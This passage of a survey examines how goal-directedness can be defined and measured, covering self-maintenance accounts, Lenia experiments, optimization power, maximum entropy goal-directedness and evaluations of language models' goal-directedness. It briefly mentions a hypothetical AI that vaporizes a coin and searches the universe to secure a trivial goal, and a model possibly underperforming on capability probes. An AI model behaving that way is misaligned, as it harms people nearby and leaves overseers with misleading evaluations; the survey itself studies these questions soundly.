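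*A Matter of Time* derives goals from the precariousness of such an organisation. Some courses of events preserve the organisation and others destroy it, and it is goal-directed if it tends toward those that preserve it. On this account, the marble is not goal-directed because it merely relaxes to equilibrium, and the thermostat is not because somebody else chose its target and sensor. The paper also proposes testing claims of autonomy by interrupting one of the constraints on which the system is supposed to depend, then observing whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way round it. The claim is weaker if the experimenters have to supply the missing part themselves.

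Barandiaran and Rama reach a similar view by considering error. If a goal is just an attractor, they argue, then whatever state a system ends up in was its goal, and the system can never fail. At the extreme, the primary goal of every living thing would be to die. Flint's square-root program illustrates the problem. When it starts from 20, it ends at the negative root. This is a mistake from the user's point of view, but the program has two attractors, and nothing in its dynamics marks either one as wrong.

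Self-maintenance gives a system a standard of success and failure, which settling into an attractor does not. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate, and the heart needs them, so a heart that pumps too slowly fails by the body's own standard. Barandiaran and Rama apply the same reasoning to behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a large set of interdependent habits amounts to a way of life, which particular actions can support or undermine.

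They then require goal-directed behaviour to begin in relation to a goal, adjust to obstacles along the way, and end in a way that makes sense given whether it succeeded. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, and the nearby shop doesn't have the right brand, but a café does. After each failure, the guest tries another means to the same end. If every means had failed, the guest would have had to give up on ginger ale and find another way to satisfy the larger goal behind it, such as feeling at ease in company. Blindly repeating a failed movement doesn't count, and neither does a marble's roll downhill, because a marble that meets a ridge comes to rest against it and does nothing further.

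Critics doubt that self-maintenance is enough to make a system goal-directed. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) objects that autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up their own production, has the defining features of a self-producing system but no purpose. Work by Busseniers and colleagues could support a reply. An autocatalytic cycle is positive feedback, so it grows until it has used up its raw materials and then stops. Because the cycle promotes itself but does not regulate itself, an account that requires regulation can exclude it.

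A worked example shows how easily the equilibrium problem can return, however. Busseniers and colleagues give an exact definition of self-maintenance for a network of chemical reactions. A set of substances is self-maintaining if all the reactions among them can take place, some number of times each, without reducing the amount of any substance. Take the two reactions

2a → b and b → a

Each substance produces the other, so the pair looks self-sustaining. But if the first reaction happens m times and the second n times, the amount of a changes by n − 2m and the amount of b by m − n. For neither to fall, n must be at least 2m and at most m, which is impossible if the reactions happen at all. The pair dwindles away. Now take

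b → c and c → b

If both reactions happen equally often, the amounts of b and c stay constant, so b and c are self-maintaining. But two substances converting into each other in a sealed flask are also a standard example of chemical equilibrium. Because this definition is based on the amounts of each substance and not on energy, it includes this chemical equivalent of the marble. To exclude it, Heylighen needs the far-from-equilibrium condition as well as self-maintenance.

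A more serious objection in *On the naturalisation of teleology* is that these accounts cannot identify an ultimate beneficiary. A cell's activity keeps the cell going, and the autonomy theorist counts the activity as successful for that reason. But a flow of water also keeps a vortex going. The theorist can reply that the cell repairs itself and the vortex does not. This difference is real but still causal, and Bedau would ask why it should give the cell interests.

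Busseniers and colleagues accept that systems sometimes have goals that are independent of their survival or go against it. Barandiaran and Rama can explain some of these goals, because the guest's ginger ale helps to maintain a social identity more than a body. It is harder to explain why someone would knowingly die for a stranger, since that ends the person's way of life along with the body.

### Accepting the marble as a weak case

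Flint avoids the equilibrium problem by accepting the ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. *Defining optimization* also counts attractors as optimization, but calls them "boring optimization" and treats agents as the more interesting class. Nagel's worry that the concept would then apply to almost everything is less troubling if optimization comes in degrees, just as temperature is useful to measure even though everything has one. The faulty thermostat remains a problem. It holds the room at 30 °C as robustly as a sound one holds it at 20 °C, so both would get the same score on a scale of robustness.

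Cool and colleagues also favour a continuous scale, and they use their experiments with Lenia to argue against Heylighen's condition. Each cell in Lenia holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the cell takes a weighted average U of the cells around it, and a fixed function G converts this average into growth or decay:

new value = old value + Δt · G(U), kept between 0 and 1

The researchers then made parts of the grid invisible. A cell near a hidden region averages only its visible neighbours, with their weights scaled up to sum to 1. If hidden cells would have carried 30% of the weight, the visible neighbours' weights are divided by 0.7. A hidden region therefore differs from an empty one, which would contribute zeros to the average.

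They tested each of four self-maintaining patterns in 3,600 trials of 2,000 steps, starting it in the middle of each of ten such environments and facing it in each of 360 directions. To decide whether a pattern had survived, they sorted its cell values by size and compared the list with that of an undisturbed specimen, so its position and direction didn't matter. A pattern had recovered if the difference stayed within its normal range for five steps in a row. It was dead if its total mass dropped below 0.01. Some patterns instead grew without limit or turned into something else.

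The Orbium pattern survived longest on average. It travelled straight until its cells began to lose information on one side, then turned away from that side, more sharply as it got closer to the hidden region. It did worst when it met a hidden region head-on. The K6s pattern came second and tended to travel along the edges of hidden regions. K4s came third and also followed edges, but in some frontal encounters it collapsed into a pulsating shape and came out in the opposite direction. S1s came last.

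The researchers traced these differences to the layout of each body. In the Orbium, the places where lost information causes a turn lie in front of the places where it causes death, so the pattern has time to turn. In S1s, losing information almost anywhere along the front is fatal. No small hidden patch killed K6s, but it turned only weakly, which suggests that steering needs some fragility.

Nothing in Lenia corresponds to energy, so it makes little sense to ask whether its patterns are far from equilibrium. Yet they recover from disturbances, reach the same form from many starting states, and steer around things that could destroy them. Cool and colleagues conclude that Heylighen's condition excludes systems because of how they relate to energy, however rich their behaviour is. They also point out that Heylighen defends the condition by appealing to intuition about the ball in the bowl.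 A computer simulating the ball would use electricity the whole time, as one running Lenia does, so this electricity use doesn't distinguish Lenia's patterns from the ball.

The objection gives some reason to doubt that energy is a universal requirement, but it depends on Lenia patterns being goal-directed, which is in dispute. Meeting the classical criteria doesn't settle this, because the marble meets them too. Autonomy theorists would probably also object that a Lenia pattern rebuilds itself at every step but doesn't help make the rule that allows it to.

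According to Cool and colleagues, Lenia patterns differ from the marble because they are free to recover differently, with a new heading. A marble can also have this freedom if it sits in a level, ring-shaped gutter, where it can come to rest at any point. If a fan blows along one stretch, a marble there will roll along the gutter and stop where the air is still. It has recovered in a new place, away from the disturbance, and it looks as if it avoids draughts. Bedau would see this as one more elaborate pendulum, while Cool and colleagues would see it as a simple case on the same scale as the Orbium.

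They leave open whether the shape of a basin is enough to place systems on such a scale. They suggest ingredients for a measure, including the attractor's number of dimensions, the link between disturbances and movement along the attractor, and the geometry near the basin's edge, but do not combine them. They tested four patterns with one kind of disturbance, and cannot yet predict from a rule alone whether its patterns will turn away.

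## How can the degree of goal-directedness be measured?

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Flint and Cool and colleagues believe, there should be some way to say how much of it a system has. One way is to count how many outcomes would have been as good as the one the system reached. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and takes the share that rank at least as high as the actual one:

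optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent brings about the fourth best. Four of the 1,024 outcomes, or one in 256, are at least that good. Since 256 is 2⁸, the score is 8 bits. Halving that fraction would add one bit.

The score depends on the preference ordering. For an agent with the opposite preferences, 1,021 of the 1,024 outcomes would be at least as good as this one, and the score would be about 0.004 bits. The score also depends on the baseline probability of each outcome, which is how likely it would be if nobody were optimizing. If the four best outcomes had a combined baseline probability of one quarter, the score would drop from 8 bits to 2.

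A preference ordering can distinguish a faulty thermostat from a working one. If people rank temperatures by closeness to 20 °C, a room at 30 °C scores badly, however firmly the thermostat holds it there. Here the people supply the ordering, but an observer who has to infer it from behaviour could give almost anything a high score. Thirty tosses of a fair coin score 30 bits if the observer supposes that somebody wanted exactly that sequence of heads and tails. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that supposing a mind shorten the total description of what happens. Specifying the wanted sequence takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so supposing a mind doesn't shorten the description.

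Readers of the essay found other difficulties. One compared two tasks that both require a string of ten million bits. If no two neighbouring bits may be equal, only two strings will do, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. If the string has to be a music file of a pleasant song, far more strings will do, so success scores less, although composing is much harder than alternating ones and zeros. Yudkowsky replied that alternation would be the harder task for anyone who could only try strings at random, and that it seems easy because people see a short program for it. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means that the score measures the size of the target and leaves out the skill and effort needed to hit it. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. Even if the AI vaporized the coin and searched the universe for signs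 that it had been tricked, it would score only about one bit.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Measures of optimization power compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) considers definitions of this kind, under which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan gives two counterexamples. A bottle holds water far more reliably with its cap screwed on than with a loose cap or none, but the cap is only a rigid object. A person's bank balance would be much lower without their liver, which keeps them alive and able to earn, but the liver is not trying to make money.

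Filan concedes that the cap is not a strong case against Yudkowsky, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. The liver is harder to dismiss because it has no such simple description.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint answers that the capped bottle has no basin wider than its target, because the water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. This is correct for an ordinary bottle. But a bottle left in the rain with a funnel and a one-way valve in its neck collects water, and refills after a spill, so Flint would have to accept it as a weak optimizing system, like the ball in the valley. *Defining optimization* still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case.

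Flint treats the liver like a part of the growing tree. In Flint's view, the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, and it is a mistake to ask which organ does the optimizing. This avoids the absurd conclusion but doesn't provide the definition Filan wanted. Filan worries that programmers may unknowingly train software that does its own optimization, and wants a test they could apply to the code before running it. Such a test has to work on a part of a system. In a later review of the essay, Filan wrote that, to Filan's knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition.

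Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind Filan, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would raise the chance of winning, but Filan is plainly trying to win.

### Predicting a mouse

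*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures goal-directedness from a system's choices instead of from outcomes. It adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and calculates how much it helps.

One approach to measuring goal-directedness uses causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram begins as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. The theorist then labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities. Decisions have no tables, because the agent's policy supplies their probabilities.

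In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The cheese's position S affects the mouse's decision D, and S and D together determine T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. The suggested utility function U is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

A clumsy mouse may still be after the cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues model every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy can attain, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random one that does exactly that well. It assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its level of success. All these policies together make up the maximum entropy policy set, Π*. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

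MEG(π) = max over π* in Π* of E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. Pa stands for the direct causes of a decision (here, the cheese's position), n is the number of options, and the logarithms are natural. A model scores higher the more probability it assigns to the actions the agent takes. The formula subtracts the score for random guessing from the best model's score.

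Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. With a single decision, each model in Π* gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is the strength with which utility governs choice. At β = 0 the modelled mouse moves at random, and as β grows it misses less and less. The best predictor has β = log 2, which makes the two actions' weights 2 and ½, and so their probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The score is

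0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that gets it four times in five scores little more than a quarter of that, because a mouse choosing at random would succeed half the time. A model that predicted a 90% success rate for this second mouse would score only 0.15.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Π* contains a policy for every attainable average utility, down to −1, and the only way to average −1 is to avoid the cheese every time. In the formula for the models, β is negative for this mouse. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. Anyone who disagrees can give the score a minus sign whenever the agent does worse than random.

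They also prove three propositions about the measure:

1. Replacing U with aU + b leaves every score unchanged, for any a other than 0. An earlier method, which plugs the utility function straight into a fixed model of behaviour, lacks this property and would rate the perfect mouse as more directed towards 2U than towards U. Since a may be negative, this proposition also covers the mouse that runs away.
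2. The score is never below 0, its value for a uniformly random policy, and never above the sum of log n over all the decisions. A policy reaches this upper limit if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one.
3. If the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility, the score is 0.

The upper limit grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives an observer more chances to see evidence of a goal. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

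### When the goal is unknown

Often an observer suspects that a system has a goal but does not know which one. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If the mouse's suspected goal concerns only whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: one that assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one that assigns higher utility to not getting it, and one that assigns the same utility to both. In larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together to predict the behaviour better. The algorithm may not find the best function, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

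The class of utility functions must not be too broad. If it includes utility functions over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always say that the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. It is therefore pointless to compute a language model's score with respect to the text it writes. If the class leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score will be misleadingly low.

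MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They scored policies that choose a random action some fraction of the time and the best action otherwise. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 with one random action in ten to 0.20 with five in ten and almost 0 with nine in ten. The best scores over the neural network's utility functions also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09.

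In a second experiment they made the goal larger and scored the optimal policy for each size:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Average best score found with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well. The score for the true reward rises slightly at four squares, which is an exception to the pattern. For a goal of one square, the search with the network found a lower score than the true reward gives, although the network should be able to represent that reward. The search can miss the best utility function, so the score it finds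 is only a lower bound.

The fall in MEG from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 for a policy with one random action in ten is surprisingly steep. This is probably because the models in Π* make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these policies' random steps are as likely to go towards the cliff as anywhere else. If so, MEG depends on which mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them.

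The score also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may take the agent to different parts of the grid and so get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments which change the environment might distinguish real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour in one setting, but they leave this to later work.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

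In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no objective measure is possible, partly from odd versions of the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. The same is true if a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

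The third proposition answers most of this. MEG measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts behaviour, so optimality alone does not raise the score. Without cheese, all policies have the same expected utility, so the most random of them is the only member of Π*, and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this result in a note, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie. The stone also scores 0, because it has only one option and log 1 is 0.

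As stated, the proposition applies to the black hole only if no arrows lead from the decision to the utility, but a theorist might well draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate. The score is still 0 in that case, because both moves lead to the same utility. It can be positive only if the theorist also records which side the mouse fell in from and lets the utility depend on that. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this is a choice about how to describe the situation, one that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

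Their cases do show that the score is a poor guide to what an agent would want in other circumstances. In an empty grid, a mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that ignores it both score 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a score of 0 does not show that the agent has no goal.

MEG is harder to apply when a second mouse races for the same cheese, because each mouse's best move then depends on the other's, whereas MEG's diagrams treat everything outside the agent as chance. Methods from game theory can handle this case, but according to Rajcic and Søgaard, the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

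### Reading goals from inside a network

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure intended to be easier to compute. It compares two ways of choosing a policy. The first picks a policy at random from all policies, and the second picks a random reward function and then a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. If both procedures are equally likely beforehand, this ratio equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy came from the second procedure, so a policy with p = 0.9 scores 9. A classifier trained on examples can estimate p. In random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay in the same state, because policies chosen for a reward function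 did this less often.

A variant uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, because an agent must look far ahead to do well on them. Xu and Rivera applied this idea to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with a learning signal from every token (a word or part of a word), and others with a signal from one random token per sequence. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it runs. On copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier rated the one-token copies as the most sparse, followed by copies trained on ten tokens and then copies trained on every token.

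Xu and Rivera's classifier evidently recognises something about how a model was trained, but their only argument that this is goal-directedness is an analogy with sparse rewards. Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used classifiers to try to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This does not refute Xu and Rivera's result, because their classifier used activations rather than weights.

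### Willingness and capability

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second kind of failure against it:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same capabilities − random performance)

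Suppose that towers built at random average 15 cm, that a model's measuring skill should let it average 17 cm, and that it actually averages 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. A model with poor skills can score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To measure the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks with the highest estimates. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite random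 disturbances, or do all of this with unknown heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

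The researchers checked whether longer conversations were confusing the models. When they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally performed better than on the whole task, so length did not fully explain the gap. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the method now matters more than the ranking.

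The score depends on the assumption that a model uses its full capability on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the researchers underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may measure each block only once because it is pursuing brevity, which would be a conflict between goals and not a lack of them. Rajcic and Søgaard think allowing for capability could handle the stone and the black hole. In both cases, however, the best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula gives 0/0.

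*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also allows for mistaken beliefs. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in 300 grids, ten times each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model saw the whole grid as text. It made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Every move was optimal in grids without internal walls, compared with 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

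Useless objects did affect the model's behaviour. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

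That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary wrong map would make a wrong move look correct, since two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%, which is odd if the reconstruction shows what the model believed. The researchers attribute this to reducing each blurred position to a single square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

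They also tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activations with those from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different square. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points where the small network had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and at other points in the text. The small network can therefore read the map in places where altering it does not change the model's behaviour, and it remains uncertain whether the model uses the map to find its way.

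## Is goal-directedness a property of the system or of our description of it?

Measuring goal-directedness requires first choosing something, such as a utility function, a baseline or a set of variables, so the score may describe only one observer's way of looking at the system rather than the system itself. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about beliefs, which Dennett's *True Believers* describes as one between realists and interpretationists. Realists think asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a virus, because there is a fact inside the person that observers can guess correctly or incorrectly. Interpretationists think it is more like asking whether someone has style or talent.

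Dennett tries to keep something of both positions. He distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, one works out what the currents in its circuits will do. In the design stance, one reads the program and assumes that it works as its programmers intended. In the intentional stance, one supposes that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and looks for a good move. Only the intentional stance is practical against a strong program. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if this stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues adopted this view for their measure.

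This seems to make having a goal depend on how clever the observer is. Lancaster University's course page *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's thought experiment about this. Martians who are superb physicists predict the stock market's closing figure days ahead by following subatomic particles, and never need to treat a broker as wanting anything. Dennett argues that they would still miss what some events have in common. If one broker orders shares by telephone and another by e-mail, the particles move quite differently, and an observer has to see both brokers as buying shares to notice the similarity.

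Other critics think good prediction is the wrong test. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting a system with the intentional stance does not reveal the mechanism that makes it act. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that outward behaviour alone is not enough to tell an agent from a good imitation.

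### Checking a machine for beliefs and goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine the system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. They assume that we already know how these states change, and give a five-step test of whether they can consistently stand for beliefs.

1. Describe the system as a machine with internal states, inputs and outputs. The next state depends, perhaps randomly, on the present state and the input, and each state has a fixed output.
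2. Propose a POMDP whose observations are the machine's inputs and whose actions are its outputs. Its hidden states and rewards need not exist anywhere outside the proposal.
3. Choose an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each internal state a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state.
4. Check that the beliefs change by Bayes's rule whenever the machine changes state.
5. Check that the output in each state is an optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

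For step 4, let ψ(h | m) be the probability of hidden state h in the belief assigned to internal state m. Let κ(h′, i | h, a) be the POMDP's probability that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i. If the machine is in state m, takes action a, receives input i and moves to state m′, then the map has to satisfy

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) / Σ_h,h″ κ(h″, i | h, a) ψ(h | m)

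An agent that stores its belief state directly, like the one in the corridor of four squares, passes step 4 automatically. Biehl and Virgo extend the idea to machines whose states represent beliefs indirectly.

A heater control with two internal states, A and B, is small enough to check by hand. Once an hour its sensor reads "cold" or "mild". Whatever state the control was in before, a "cold" reading puts it in state A, with the heater on, and a "mild" reading puts it in state B, with the heater off.

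Suppose the hidden state is the weather outside. In the proposed POMDP, each hour is cold or mild with equal probability, regardless of earlier weather or what the heater does, and the sensor is right with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 for each hour the heater is on in cold weather or off in mild weather, and 0 otherwise. Let state A be the belief that the weather is cold with probability 0.8, and state B the belief that it is cold with probability 0.2.

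Before each reading, the probability of cold is 0.5. After the reading "cold", Bayes's rule gives

(0.5 · 0.8) / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.8

which is the belief assigned to A, the state that the control enters. After "mild" the same calculation gives 0.2, the belief assigned to B. In state A, having the heater on earns an expected reward of 0.8 and having it off earns 0.2. In state B these figures are reversed. Since the heater cannot affect later weather, the best action for this hour is also the best overall, so the control passes both checks.

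This interpretation doesn't work for every model of the weather. Suppose the POMDP has each hour's weather repeat the previous hour's with probability 0.9. State A stands for a 0.8 probability of cold, so when the control is in A, the probability that the next hour is cold is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74, and another reading of "cold" raises it to 0.92. But the control stays in A, which still stands for 0.8. Changing the probabilities assigned to the two states doesn't help, because earlier readings still matter in persistent weather and this control doesn't store them. If the sensor is informative but fallible, no interpretation map can make the control a Bayesian observer of such weather.

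Some very different interpretations of the same controller do fit. Suppose the sensor is *wrong* with probability 0.8, and the reward comes from heating in mild weather and not in cold. State A now represents the belief that the weather is probably mild, and having the heater on is again the best action. The controller therefore passes with the opposite goal, because the change in its supposed beliefs cancels the change in its goal. It would also pass if every reward were zero, since every action would then be optimal.

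The beliefs don't have to be true either. The control would still pass if someone installed it in the Arctic, where it is never mild. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, because they want to allow for an agent with a mistaken model of its world. But they do require exact Bayesian updating, which rules out most animals and anyone who only approximates the calculation.

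### A goal for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They suppose that a theorist knows how likely the system is to take each action after any sequence of inputs. The theorist then invents an environment that includes a success signal, which the system may be unable to detect. If no other behaviour is more likely to produce success at least once in this environment, the theorist may describe the system as believing that it is in this environment and wanting success.

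Every system can be described as acting optimally towards some goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a "doom environment", where success never happens. All behaviours there have the same probability of success, zero, so each of them is optimal. This description is trivial because it fits a stone and a chess champion equally well.

A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one, so that someone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could work out exactly what the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such a description if and only if it is deterministic.

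The first half of the proof constructs an environment for any deterministic system. For the heater control, the environment would supply readings of "cold" and "mild" at random. It would produce success with probability ¾ each hour, as long as the control responded to each reading in its usual way. If the control ever responded differently, success would become impossible from then on. The control never does, so the probability that it has not succeeded after ten hours is (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million, and this probability approaches zero over time. Any other behaviour has some chance of deviating from the usual responses before it succeeds, and therefore of never succeeding.

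The second half shows that random behaviour is never the only optimal kind. Suppose a system tosses a coin and turns left on heads and right on tails. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always turning left and always turning right. At least one of these must do at least as well as the average, so the coin-tosser is not uniquely best.

These results show that goal-directed systems cannot be identified by testing whether their behaviour is optimal for *some* combination of beliefs and goal, because every system passes. Requiring the behaviour to be the only optimal one does not fix the test, since a clock then passes and a person who settles a choice by tossing a coin fails. The results do not affect measures that restrict the goals in advance, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness. McGregor and colleagues accept that some of their descriptions are much more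 fruitful than others, and that their framework cannot rank them.

They suspect that taking the system's limits into account may help. Their example is a driver with no memory who has to leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look the same, so the driver can only turn off with some fixed probability p at each one. The driver succeeds by passing the first exit and taking the second, which has probability (1 − p)p. The best value is p = ½, which succeeds a quarter of the time, while always turning or never turning always fails. Random behaviour is therefore uniquely optimal among drivers without memory, so the link between unique goals and determinism does not hold for systems with such limits.

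McGregor and colleagues also find that Bayes's rule needs an adjustment when the goal is to succeed at least once. Suppose a system succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 but can't tell whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, and action B would bring a first success if it failed. Ordinary updating makes A look better. But a second success adds nothing toward the goal, so an optimal system chooses B and behaves as though it had learned that it had not yet succeeded. The beliefs a theorist attributes to the system therefore depend partly on its goal.

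### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) rank descriptions in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by a function that it optimises. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. Describing the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, even though the network chooses moves without searching ahead. A thermostat is borderline because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple.

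Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal probability at the start. Let D be the probability that device descriptions, averaged by their prior weights, give to the observed behaviour, and let G be the same for agent descriptions. Then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Ideally, each description has a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This deals with the trivial goals much as Yudkowsky dealt with the coin tosses, since a goal that rewards only the system's exact behaviour does not shorten the description of that behaviour.

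Nobody can compute the ideal version, so the researchers demonstrated the idea with small sets of descriptions of an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the object was trying to reach one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the object's last move and the contents of the square in front. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the observed moves, so a lower score means a better description.

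| Behaviour | Score as device | Score as agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | nearly 100,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |

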